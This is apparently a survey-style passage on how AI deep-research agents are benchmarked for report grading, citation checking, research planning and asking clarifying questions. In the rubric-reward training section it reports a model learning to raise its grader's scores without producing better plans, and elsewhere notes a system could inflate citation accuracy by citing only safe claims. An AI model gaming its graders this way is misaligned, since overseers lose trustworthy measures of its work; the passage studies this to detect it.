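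Researchers can still use agreement with one expert to detect a grouping that is close to random, or to check whether a change, such as the forced depth, moved a model's trees away from a specialist's view of the field. But they can't use it to show that a different tree is worse. A survey of language-model agents could reasonably sort the papers by method or by application, and a model that chose application would lose points against an expert who chose method. Several expert trees for each topic would help separate errors from legitimate differences. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which people would read surveys built on better and worse taxonomies.

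Checking for overlapping categories does not separate the models' category trees from the experts', even if a model judge grades much as people do. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade trees on a five-point scale, and its grades closely matched those of human experts, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89. Under the same rubric, 75.9% of the models' trees had overlapping categories, but an embedding-based version of that check found overlap in 80.6% of the experts' trees.

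### Grading a report against a reference report

Graders of whole reports face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because two good reports on one question can differ in facts, structure and conclusions. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing each report with a reference report on the same question. Specialists wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. The tasks cover 22 fields, in a mix based on 44,019 research requests from users of a chatbot with web search.

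The grading method, RACE, has a model judge write the criteria for each task. The judge first divides the weight among four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It then writes weighted criteria for each dimension and scores both reports from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The total for a report R is

S(R) = Σ W_d × w_dk × s_dk(R),

where W_d is the weight of dimension d, w_dk is the weight of criterion k within it, s_dk(R) is the report's score on that criterion, and the sum runs over all criteria. The final score is

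S(report) ÷ [S(report) + S(reference)],

usually multiplied by 100. A report as good as the reference gets 50. If the report's total is 7.8 and the reference's is 6.5, the final score is 54.5, so a total that is 20% higher adds only 4.5 points.

The reference reports came from Google's Gemini Deep Research in April 2025. Du and colleagues used them because a judge given one report at a time tends to score everything highly. They also remove the citations from each report before RACE grades it, since long or complex citations can distort the judge's scores. RACE therefore can't reward a report for good sources, and a false statement lowers the score only if the judge recognises that it is false.

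To compare RACE with people, Du and colleagues had three specialists grade four systems' reports on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. For every pair of reports, the researchers checked whether RACE and the specialists' average grades ranked the same one higher. They did in 71.33% of cases, compared with 66.56% for RACE without the reference report and 58.89% for a simple request for a grade. The specialists agreed with each other 68.44% of the time.

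These figures support using RACE in place of one more human grader, but they don't show that it grades better than a specialist. An average of three grades is less noisy than one person's grade, so it is probably easier to agree with. Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 99.54% between RACE's average scores and the specialists'. That figure comes from only four systems, and the simple request for a grade reached 98.89%, so it is weak evidence for RACE in particular. For individual tasks, the correlation was about 0.60 after Du and colleagues removed 13 tasks on which the specialists' grades were inconsistent.

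### Checking the citations

A separate method, FACT, deals with the citations that RACE removes. A model extracts each statement that has a citation, pairs it with the cited web address and merges duplicates. The software then fetches the page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement. If a report on task t has n_t such pairs and the pages support s_t of them, then

- citation accuracy is the average of s_t ÷ n_t over all tasks, and a report with no citations counts as 0, and
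- effective citations is the average of s_t over all tasks.

Suppose a system writes two reports, one with support for 9 of its 10 pairs and the other with support for 70 of its 100. Its citation accuracy is (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ 2, or 80%, and it has (9 + 70) ÷ 2, or 39.5, effective citations per task.

In 2025 the products ranked differently on effective citations and accuracy. Gemini averaged 111.2 effective citations with an accuracy of 81.4%, while Perplexity averaged 31.3 with an accuracy of 90.2%. OpenAI averaged 40.8 and had the lowest accuracy of the three, at 78.0%. High counts partly reflect length, since longer reports have more room for citations.

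FACT also leaves out statements without citations, so a system could raise its accuracy by citing only its safest claims. FACT can't establish that a source is reliable or that a claim is true, because a page can support a false statement. Fetching live pages also adds noise. Shen and colleagues note that some failures in such tests come from timeouts and sites that block automated access.

### Rubrics written for each task

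Graders can use a rubric to check a report without a reference report. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks from daily life, business and academia that require current information from the web. The tasks took more than 1,500 hours to write. Checklists cover content and presentation. Rubric trees break a broad criterion into narrower checks, and cover whether the citations are accurate and easy to trace. Separate measures cover consistency and depth of analysis.

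The tasks depend on current information, so they have no fixed answers to compare with. According to Shen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes checking expensive and noisy. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a rival benchmark whose criteria people wrote from scratch, objects that language models drafted LiveResearchBench's rubrics and people only reviewed them, so the drafts may have influenced what the reviewers thought to ask for.

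*DRACO* (2026) comes from Perplexity, which sells one of the systems tested. Its 100 tasks started as real requests to Perplexity's research product from users who had shown dissatisfaction with an answer. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific and often broader. Twenty-six specialists then wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. The rubrics have an average of 39.3 criteria per task, about half of them on factual accuracy.

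A judge decides whether a report meets each criterion. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, as low as −500 for dangerous medical advice. The score is the total weight of the criteria the report meets, divided by the total of the positive weights and limited to between 0% and 100%. Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 10, 10 and 5, and a fault worth −10. If a report meets one of the criteria worth 10 and the one worth 5, but also has the fault, its score is (10 + 5 − 10) ÷ 25, or 20%.

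Perplexity's own system ranked first:

| System | Judge: Gemini 3 Pro | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 75.5% | 50.4% |
| Perplexity (Claude Opus 4.5) | 67.2% | 70.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 61.4% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
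| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 58.7% | 31.9% |

Parts of the design worked against Perplexity. The requests came from its dissatisfied users, and the specialists had to revise any rubric on which its system scored above 90%. But the tasks reflect the kind of work Perplexity's customers bring, which it has the most reason to optimise for, so its lead is weaker evidence than the same lead would be on an outside benchmark.

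The choice of judge changed the leading score by 25 points. The top four systems kept their order with all three judges, but OpenAI's o3 system and Claude Opus 4.5 swapped places. Perplexity chose Gemini 3 Pro as the main judge after an internal comparison with human graders, but *DRACO* does not report how often they agreed.

### Scores in late 2026

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, compares the company's own system with three current products. GPT-5.5 was the judge for both versions of DeepResearch Bench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for ResearchRubrics.

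| System | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 |

The first column uses RACE, on which the best entry on the official leaderboard scored 55.99 in mid-September. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research product, which wrote the reference reports, scored 49.98, close to the 50 that indicates a tie with the reference. A score of 55.99 corresponds to a total about 27% higher than the reference's, so progress since April 2025 is larger than the six-point difference may make it seem. LongCat's lead of 0.30 over ChatGPT is too small to mean much. The 71.33% agreement with specialists was measured for a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on reports written in 2025, so it may not hold for GPT-5.5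 and today's reports.

DeepResearch Bench II replaces the reference report with 9,430 criteria drawn from articles by experts. A report passes a criterion only if it contains the specific fact or inference. The four systems passed 81% to 87% of the criteria on presentation but only 42% to 46% of those on information, so their reports left out more than half of the facts that the experts included. Some of those omissions may be reasonable, just as a taxonomy can differ from an expert's without being worse.

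The report on LongCat also shows how much the harness contributes. An earlier LongCat model scored 33.13 on DeepResearch Bench II when it searched in a ReAct loop and then wrote the report directly. It scored 48.68 in a harness where several agents first agree on a detailed outline, separate agents research and write each section, and editors remove the overlaps. Switching to the newer model added less than 3 points. The two harnesses may have used different amounts of computation, so dividing the work among agents may not explain the whole gain.

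In a test on a subset of the tasks, Meituan removed or simplified parts of the new harness one at a time. Removing the editors lowered the score only from 48.68 to 48.60. Having a single agent research and write the whole report lowered it to 45.64, and simplifying the planning stage lowered it to 44.65. Meituan graded each report only once and had already used these tasks during development, so the exact differences are uncertain, but planning the report seems to have mattered more than editing it.

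## Tests of research planning

In LongCat's harness, planning means agreeing on the outline of a report. Researchers also use the word for three activities that call for different skills:

- Splitting a question into searches. An agent that has to find out whether a reminder app helps patients take their tablets might look separately for trials of such apps, for ways to measure tablet use and for the reasons patients stop.
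- Designing a study. The agent states a hypothesis and chooses a method, a comparison group and something to measure.
- Changing course after a result. If most patients ignore the app after two weeks, the agent has to decide whether to change the app, the study or the hypothesis.

Tests of deep research systems mostly cover how a system splits up a question. The agent in *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks for businesses, has a "research planning" step that breaks a question into areas to investigate or smaller queries. *DAGent* (2026) proposes a planning method for deep research and tests it on BrowseComp-Plus and on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Questions in both benchmarks have short answers, so a better plan raises the score only if it leads to the right answer.

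*DeepResearch Arena* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks on study design. ARE-bench does too, and agents score low at that stage. The outlines that CycleResearcher writes for its papers also involve some study design. *Sci∏vot* (SciPivot in plain letters; Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests changes of course at turning points in real projects.

### Comparing a plan with a published paper

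Suppose an agent proposes to test a reminder app on 200 patients with high blood pressure. A nurse would install the app and explain it, and researchers would count the patients' leftover tablets each month. They would then compare three months of app use with the three months before. The plan lacks a matched control, meaning a group of similar patients who get the nurse's visit and the monthly counts but no app. Without one, nobody can tell whether an improvement came from the app or from the extra attention.

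One way to grade the plan is to compare its steps with those of a published study. If the study used the agent's four steps plus a matched control, the agent's plan has a precision of 1, a recall of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.89. A rival plan might include a proper control but give the app to whole clinics and measure drug levels in the blood. If only three of its five steps match the study's, its F1 is 0.60. The comparison penalises an unusual method more than a missing control, and it can't detect a flaw that the published study shares.

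*ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as Dr.Mi-Bench, scores planning, retrieval and reasoning separately. It has 200 tasks based on research papers and reviews from ten disciplines. For each paper, doctoral candidates in the field wrote a question, a plan of 5 to 10 sub-tasks, a list of sources and a set of true-or-false statements. GPT-4o judges the agents' plans and reports.

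| Stage | What the grader checks | Scores of 2025 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Overlap between the agent's sub-tasks and the experts' | F1 of 27.6% (Gemini only) |
| Retrieval, research papers | Whether the agent found the source paper | 62% to 76% |
| Retrieval, reviews | Overlap with the review's reference list | IoU below 4% |
| Reasoning | Whether the report agrees with the true-or-false statements | Accuracy of 23% to 60% |

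Gemini was the only one of the five systems that showed its plan. Its F1 is close to the 24% to 28% that five leading language models of the time scored on planning alone. (Guo and colleagues also report an "accuracy" for planning, which they define as IoU, but the figures are identical to precision.)

The experts' plans are more like paper outlines than study designs. One task is about how concrete containing biochar, a kind of charcoal, can help the construction industry reduce its emissions. The sub-tasks include summarising the industry's emissions, describing how to make the material and discussing its benefits. None involves choosing a method or a control. A low score therefore shows that models divide a topic differently from the person who outlined the paper, which is weak evidence about their ability to design experiments.

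Guo and colleagues conclude that planning is the strongest limit on the quality of the final report. When they gave OpenAI's research product the experts' plan, its reasoning accuracy rose from 58.65% to 70.93%. Gemini gained much less, scoring 60.5% with the plan and 59.9% in the main test. The experiment was probably small, because all its scores for finding research papers are multiples of 10%, as they would be with ten papers.

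The experts' plans also contain part of the answer. The plan in the concrete example includes summarising measurements that "show lightweight density, adequate strength, and controlled water absorption", and several of the true-or-false statements are about those properties. A plan for a study that nobody has done yet can't contain its results, so the 12-point gain doesn't show how much better planning would help with new research.

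The reasoning scores also have problems. About 65% of the statements are true, so answering "true" every time would beat all five systems. Some answers in the key also look wrong. In the concrete example, the key marks as false the statement that the material's water absorption does not exceed 50%, although the annotators' summary gives 19.4% for the main version.

### Grading a plan by a rubric

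A rubric can explicitly require a matched control. If it has ten criteria of equal weight and the plan for the app study fails only this one, the plan scores 90%, the same as a plan that misses only a minor criterion. If the rubric omits the criterion, the plan scores 100%. A lenient judge might also accept the comparison with the previous three months as a control.

DeepResearch Arena uses rubrics that a model writes for each task. Wan and colleagues took the tasks from recordings of more than 200 academic seminars in 12 disciplines, because research problems come up in live discussion and such recordings are rarely in models' training data. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out promising remarks from the transcripts, such as those describing a gap in existing work or a testable hypothesis, and turned them into more than 10,000 tasks on synthesising earlier work, designing a study or solution, and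 evaluating results. A smaller model ranked the tasks by comparing them in pairs, and Wan and colleagues tested agents on the top 100.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer against a checklist it had written for the task. It also extracted the key facts from the web pages that the answer cited and counted how many the answer supported. The table gives the results for six of the eight models on the English tasks.

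| Model | Checklist score | Key facts supported | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 4.03 | 77.2% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.81 | 78.7% | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.97 | 65.1% | 23.9 |
| Grok 4 | 2.97 | 83.3% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.43 | 77.8% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.23 | 78.7% | 3.8 |

GPT-4o mini supported as large a share of the key facts as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it cited about an eighth as many sources. The key facts come from the pages that each answer cites, so an agent can score well by citing few sources. The plan for the app study would get full marks on this measure if it described its sources accurately. The checklist scores separate the models better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, including its own, and came second. The scores also combine all three kinds of task, so they don't measure study design separately.

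### Training a model to write plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics both to grade plans and to train a model to write them. The method has four steps:

1. Llama 4 Maverick reads a paper and writes up to three research goals, each describing a problem that the paper's authors faced, with 15 draft criteria for a good plan.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 narrows the criteria to ten and picks the best goal from each paper.
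3. Qwen3-30B writes plans of up to 750 words for the goal without seeing the criteria.
4. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B, which does see the criteria, grades the plans, and training makes plans with high grades more likely.

A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfies seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus a penalty if the plan is too long.

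One goal is to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. Some criteria repeat requirements in the goal, for example that the method must be fully automatic. Others, such as learning by trial and error and deciding when to stop revising, come from the paper's solution. Criteria taken from the solution can penalise a good alternative, as can comparison with a published plan.

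For the main test, 25 machine learning experts compared plans that the model wrote for 100 goals before and after training. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
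| Which is sounder, for example in checking for confounders? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average overall rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated, although one of the seven guidelines is to use money and effort efficiently. Qwen3-30B judged plans poorly on that guideline. Its grades for efficiency rose during training, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell.

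After about 120 training steps, the overall grades from the two models also diverged. Qwen3-30B's grades kept rising, but Claude Sonnet 4's stopped rising, and the plans had begun to include superfluous details. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. An agent that learns from a rubric can learn to raise its grader's scores without doing better work, and a second grader that isn't used in training helps to detect this.

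The experts judged 84% of the criteria to be necessary for a good plan, so the rubrics were reasonable, but applying them is harder. When three leading models compared the same pairs of plans, their majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance-level agreement). Scores averaged over many plans can still be useful, but a model's verdict on a single plan is unreliable.

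Rubric scores also depend on how fully a plan is written out. In a development test, Llama 4 Maverick's summaries of the papers' own solutions met 24.1% of the criteria, compared with 29.7% for plans from a trained model with four billion parameters. The summaries were vague, so their lower score doesn't show that the published studies were worse than the small model's plans.

### Carrying the plan out

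Someone could also run the app study and judge the outcome. This would expose practical problems, such as patients whose phones can't run the app. But if patients took 60% of their tablets before and 75% after, the study would look like a success even if the nurse's visit caused the increase. A reviewer would still have to notice the missing control, or another team would have to repeat the study with one.

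Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out 43 ideas in natural language processing. Human experts had written 19, and an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. A further project ended early because the idea was too vague to implement. Each researcher received a random idea on a topic they had chosen, without knowing its source, and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then rated the papers, and Si and colleagues compared these ratings with earlier ratings of the ideas alone, both out of 10.

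| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas were rated higher than the human ideas before execution and lower afterwards, and their ratings fell significantly more on all four measures. It is less clear whether the human ideas were better in the end, because the final differences are not significant when each idea counts once. Some are significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent.

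Within each group, the early ratings predicted almost none of the variation in the later ones. The correlation between predicted and final effectiveness was 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For overall ratings, it was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. These estimates are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54. Noise in ratings from a handful of reviewers also lowers any correlation. The study therefore can't exclude a moderate link, but it doesn't support using such ratings to pick the ideas that will work.

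The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before execution, they often assumed the method would work and rarely mentioned the experimental design. Afterwards, they noticed missing baselines, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. One reviewer of a model's idea objected that the experiments compared it only with the simplest alternatives, a weakness much like the missing control in the app study. Changes to the plans explain little of the drop. In six projects, the researchers replaced an expensive human evaluation that the model had proposed with an automatic one, but leaving those projects out did not change the conclusions.

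The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the size of the drop may differ in other fields and for current models. The result still matters for rubric-trained plans, because Goel and colleagues' experts judged which plan would lead to better results, and that is the kind of forecast that failed here. Choosing between two plans for the same goal may be easier than rating unrelated ideas, but nobody carried out the plans to check the experts' judgments.

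Executing research plans takes too much work for most benchmarks, since the 43 projects took more than 4,000 hours. Sun and colleagues describe a less laborious test, ForeSci, which has models choose research directions from the literature up to a cutoff date and evaluates the choices against later papers.

### Changing course during a project

Researchers also change their plans during a project, sometimes because of a result and sometimes because of something they read. *LitPivot* (2026) examined meeting notes from four computer science projects and found 21 changes of direction prompted by the literature. In nine cases, the team moved away from existing work to make its idea more original, and in the other twelve it adopted an established practice or strengthened the study's validity.

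SciPivot tests models on decisions that agents got wrong in real projects. Over about six months, senior researchers supervised agents on 26 projects in six scientific fields and repeatedly overruled their plans. In each of the 248 cases, the model chooses between the agent's plan and the corrected one. The model can read the project's files as they stood before the correction, including code, experimental logs and progress notes, but it can't run experiments.

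In one case, a small language model had scored zero on three groups of programming problems, and the agent planned to repeat the test with a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small one. A later check found that the scoring software had failed to extract the answers from the model's text, and regrading found 70 correct answers among the 480 that had scored zero. Switching to a larger model would not have fixed the software.

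Sun and colleagues tested five models and 13 doctoral students and postdocs who were new to the projects. Random choice would score 50%.

| Who chose | With the project's files | With the two plans only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers new to the project | 73.4% | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% |

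The cases aren't a representative sample of research decisions, so scores below 50% don't mean these models choose wrongly in most of them. Every case begins with a plan that a language model proposed and a person rejected, so models with similar habits will tend to favour it. Sun and colleagues also kept mainly cases on which the models' answers varied. The comparison with people is more informative, although the human participants had an AI assistant to explain the files. It is also uncertain whether the corrected plan is better, because a project normally follows only one of the two plans and can't show how the other would have turned out.

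All five models did worse when they could read the project's files, although for GPT-6 Astra the difference was within the margin of error. The files contain the earlier agent's explanations, including its mistakes. In the programming case, Claude Opus 5 accepted a claim in a progress note that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault, and did not verify it in the code. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect when they planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers.

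Asking the models to reconsider helped only a little. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after one review and fell to 42.3% after a second. The first review corrected 422 wrong choices but reversed 302 correct ones. In the programming case, Claude Opus 5 switched to the corrected plan on its first review and back to the larger model on its second.

The right size of an experiment depends on what the team needs to learn from it, so a simple rule such as "start small" wouldn't always pick the better plan. In one case, the better plan was to try 20 items per condition before running 200, because the setup was untested. In another, it was to replace three short training runs with one full-length run, because short runs could only repeat a known failure.

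### Everyday tasks that people find easy

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, look at smaller decisions. Their benchmark, AARRI-Bench, has 82 tasks that researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students, wrote from their own experience of working with agents. They aimed for tasks that are straightforward for a person but likely to trip up an agent. The tasks fall into four categories:

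- Context tasks require background knowledge of a field, for example to judge whether data are plausible.
- Mindset tasks require independent judgement, such as disagreeing with an instruction or recognising a dead end.
- Interaction tasks involve using existing tools and working with people.
- Hands-on tasks involve coding, data processing and setting up experiments.

Test scripts check the final result and mark each task as passed or failed. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, success rates ranged from 51.3% to 68.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best model in all three harnesses.

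| Harness with Claude Opus 4.7 | Context | Mindset | Interaction | Hands-on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 64.7% | 76.9% | 76.2% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 52.9% | 76.9% | 71.4% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude Code | 55.9% | 76.9% | 66.7% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a minimal harness such as Mini-SWE-Agent distracts a strong model less than one with many features, but the evidence is weak. Judging by the category scores, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 56 tasks with Mini-SWE-Agent and 51 with each of the other harnesses. (Hermes Agent's overall score should then be 62.2%. The published figure differs, perhaps because it leaves out some runs.) Hermes Agent did better than Mini-SWE-Agent with two of the other models, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

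The mindset tasks most resemble the decisions in SciPivot, and Claude Opus 4.7 did better on them than on the hands-on tasks in every harness. But the percentages correspond to 10 of 13 mindset tasks and 8 of 14 hands-on tasks, and there are too few tasks to show that agents are better at recognising a dead end than at setting up an experiment.

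## Requests and evidence with missing information

In SciPivot's programming case, the agent could have found the fault in the project's own code. Other missing information isn't in any file or paper that the agent can read. Sometimes only the user knows it, for example which patients a request refers to, and the agent has to ask. Sometimes nobody knows it yet, and the agent has to choose an observation or experiment that will supply it. (A search question that no paper matches is different, because the request itself is complete.)

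### When a question is worth asking

A question takes up the user's time and delays the work, so an agent should ask only when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the penalty for asking. Suppose a user wants trials of reminder apps "in older patients", and the agent assigns a 60% probability to the reading "over 65" and 40% to "over 80". The right reading scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking deducts 0.1. If the agent guesses, its best choice is "over 65", with an expected score of 0.6. If it asks, it will get the reading right and score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The answer raises the expected score by 0.4 before the 0.1 deduction, so the agent should ask.

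More generally, if the likeliest reading has probability p and a question that settles the matter costs c, the agent should ask when

1 − p > c.

If asking a question lowers the agent's score by 0.1, the agent should guess only when it is more than 90% sure of what the user means. An overconfident agent may guess when it should ask. If it is 95% sure of a reading that is right 60% of the time, it expects to score 0.95 by guessing and doesn't ask. An agent can also ask the wrong question. If it asks whether the user wants recent trials, it still doesn't know which of the two age groups the user means, and its expected score falls to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

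### Hiding a detail from the agent

Researchers usually test whether agents ask for missing information by removing a detail from a complete request. A language model simulates the user who made the request and reveals the detail if the agent asks. The researchers then repeat the task with the full context. If the agent succeeds only with the full context, it could use the information but failed to get it.

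*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang et al., 2025) uses this design for 210 web-search questions on general subjects. Each question describes a little-known answer using only features that it shares with a better-known alternative. One asks about a team sport in which players take turns hitting a projectile that often exceeds 100 miles per hour. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport, but the description also fits baseball. The hidden context explains that players hit a plastic puck with a long, whip-like rod and defenders block it with wooden boards. The simulated user, GPT-4o, can answer only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

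The table gives the accuracy of five of the models with different tools.

| Model | Search only | Questions only | Search and questions | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.52% | 25.24% | 13.73% | 67.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.29% | 15.24% | 11.74% | 65.28% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.81% | 12.86% | 10.00% | 71.50% |
| GPT-4o | 7.77% | 7.62% | 7.62% | 40.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.25% | 15.71% | 7.46% | 59.07% |

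Among 17 models that could both search and ask the user questions, GPT-5 scored highest, at 13.73%. None of the eight models tested in every mode did better with both tools than with questions alone. Agents with a search tool probably search when they should ask, even though searching cannot reveal what the user has in mind, such as which sport they mean.

The scores are low partly by design. Deng and colleagues revised any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking. The correct answer is also always the less popular of the two candidates. In ordinary use, most people who describe something like baseball mean baseball, so assuming the obvious reading does less harm there than it does here.

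### How often agents ask, and what forcing them changes

GPT-5 asked a question in 31% of its rounds, a little over one per task, and usually answered after using fewer than half of its ten rounds. GLM-4.5 asked almost no questions. Overconfidence is a likely reason, since GPT-5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 69 percentage points on average.

Deng and colleagues also required agents to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. The table compares results on a sample of 50 tasks when agents had to ask at least ten questions, the highest minimum, and when they could choose how many to ask, with a limit of 20 rounds.

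| Model | Questions per task, free choice | Accuracy | Questions per task, forced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.9 | 20% | 11.6 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.5 | 10% | 12.6 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8 | 8% | 10.5 | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 8% | 14.9 | 2% |

Forcing GPT-5 to ask more questions doubled its accuracy, so it could use more answers than it chose to seek. It was still far less accurate than with full context. GPT-4o mini did worse when forced to ask more, but by only three correct answers across 50 tasks.

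The quality of the questions also varied. On the same number of tasks, GPT-4o mini asked 269 questions without being forced and GPT-5 asked 113, but Deng and colleagues classed only 21.5% of GPT-4o mini's as useful, compared with 38.1% of GPT-5's. In one failed run on the Hornussen question, an agent asked four questions and made three searches, all about features of hockey, and answered "ice hockey". GPT-5's accuracy rose to 25.71% when the simulated user could reply in full sentences, so the yes-or-no format explains only part of the gap.

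### Missing details in scientific requests

An agent needs to know a field to notice that a scientific request is incomplete. Someone who asks for a simulation of flow past a cylinder may forget to give the Reynolds number, which largely determines whether the flow is smooth or turbulent. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin et al., 2026) contains 1,142 requests in computational science with missing or contradictory details. The agent can talk to a simulated user for up to 11 turns and then writes a full specification of the task.

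An agent might fill in the correct Reynolds number without asking, by luck or because textbooks often use it. Somasekharan and colleagues therefore divide correct specifications into those where the agent resolved every problem with the user and those where it silently assumed something. If 60 of 100 specifications are correct and the agent discussed every problem in 45 of them, the final resolution rate is 60%, the conversation-grounded rate is 45% and the silent rate is 15%. All tested models made some silent assumptions or corrections.

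The best model resolved only 52.7% of the fluid-mechanics requests with missing details. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 18.2% of them, compared with 86.1% of cases from a general-purpose test of clarification. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which gives the agent credit only if it resolves every problem in a request. A request can have up to ten problems, so small failure rates add up, as they do over the stages of a project.

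Recent models do well when each missing fact is scored separately. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused 40 of these requests in *PersonaScienceBench* and found that Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 99% of the required facts, GPT-6 Astra 89% and GPT-5 nano 63%. Each model played the user it was questioning, so its score depends partly on how well it answers questions. The InteractComp results come from 2025 models and may understate how readily current models ask for missing information.

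### Gaps in descriptions of a research method

A research idea can also be incomplete without its author noticing. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 660 descriptions of research methods, each with one important gap. A gap is important if two competent programmers could make materially different choices about the core method, with nothing to show which choice is right. For example, a description may call for a comparison network with the same number of "activated parameters" without defining the term, which leaves the size of the network open. In 163 cases, the gap had held up someone trying to implement or reproduce published work. Ma and colleagues created the other 497 by altering one detail in a complete description.

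On the 163 real gaps, GPT-5.6-Sol proposed a suitable question or check in only 13.6% of cases when it had to find the gap itself, but in 80.6% when Ma and colleagues told it what the gap was. This suggests that its main difficulty was finding the gaps. It also judged 31% of the incomplete descriptions ready for implementation and 34% of the complete ones not ready, so it would both miss necessary questions and ask needless ones.

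The test format affects how well models seem to find gaps. GPT-5.6-Sol identified the right gap in 40.5% of cases when it only had to describe the gap, but in 16.0% when it also had to classify the gap. Ma and colleagues report that, on a matched sample, people located the gaps better than the models did.

If nobody notices that a description is missing information, code written from it may run without errors and still implement the wrong method. In a test on 20 altered descriptions, 70% of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs ran, but only 30% implemented the intended detail. With the missing information supplied, 95% ran and 90% implemented it. Ma and colleagues also confirmed such gaps in 7 of the 24 model-written proposals that researchers carried out in Si and colleagues' study.

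### Questions during a longer task

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets a deep research system ask the user one round of questions during planning, up to three during research and one before it writes its report. At each point, the model weighs the benefit of resolving an ambiguity against the burden of interrupting the user. To create the tasks, a language model shortened the 100 requests from DeepResearch Bench by 10% to 90%. A simulated user answers the questions from a reference report written for the original request. The score measures how closely the system's report matches the reference report's content and how well it covers the original request.

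Being able to ask questions raised the average score across seven models from 2025 by 6.39 points out of 100. Scores rose on 74.4% of the tasks and fell on 19.9%. Feng and colleagues compared single runs, so chance probably explains some of the falls. An answer can also lead an agent to focus on the wrong part of a subject.

Asking more questions did not reliably bring larger gains. Grok-4.1-Fast averaged 1.08 rounds of questions and gained 7.97 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.41 rounds and gained 6.43. Timing seems to matter more, since an early answer can guide all the searches that follow. In a test of two models on 30 tasks, asking questions only during planning helped more than asking only at either later stage. Llama 4 Maverick gained 8.8 points from questions during planning, 4.2 from questions during research and 1.7 from questions before writing.

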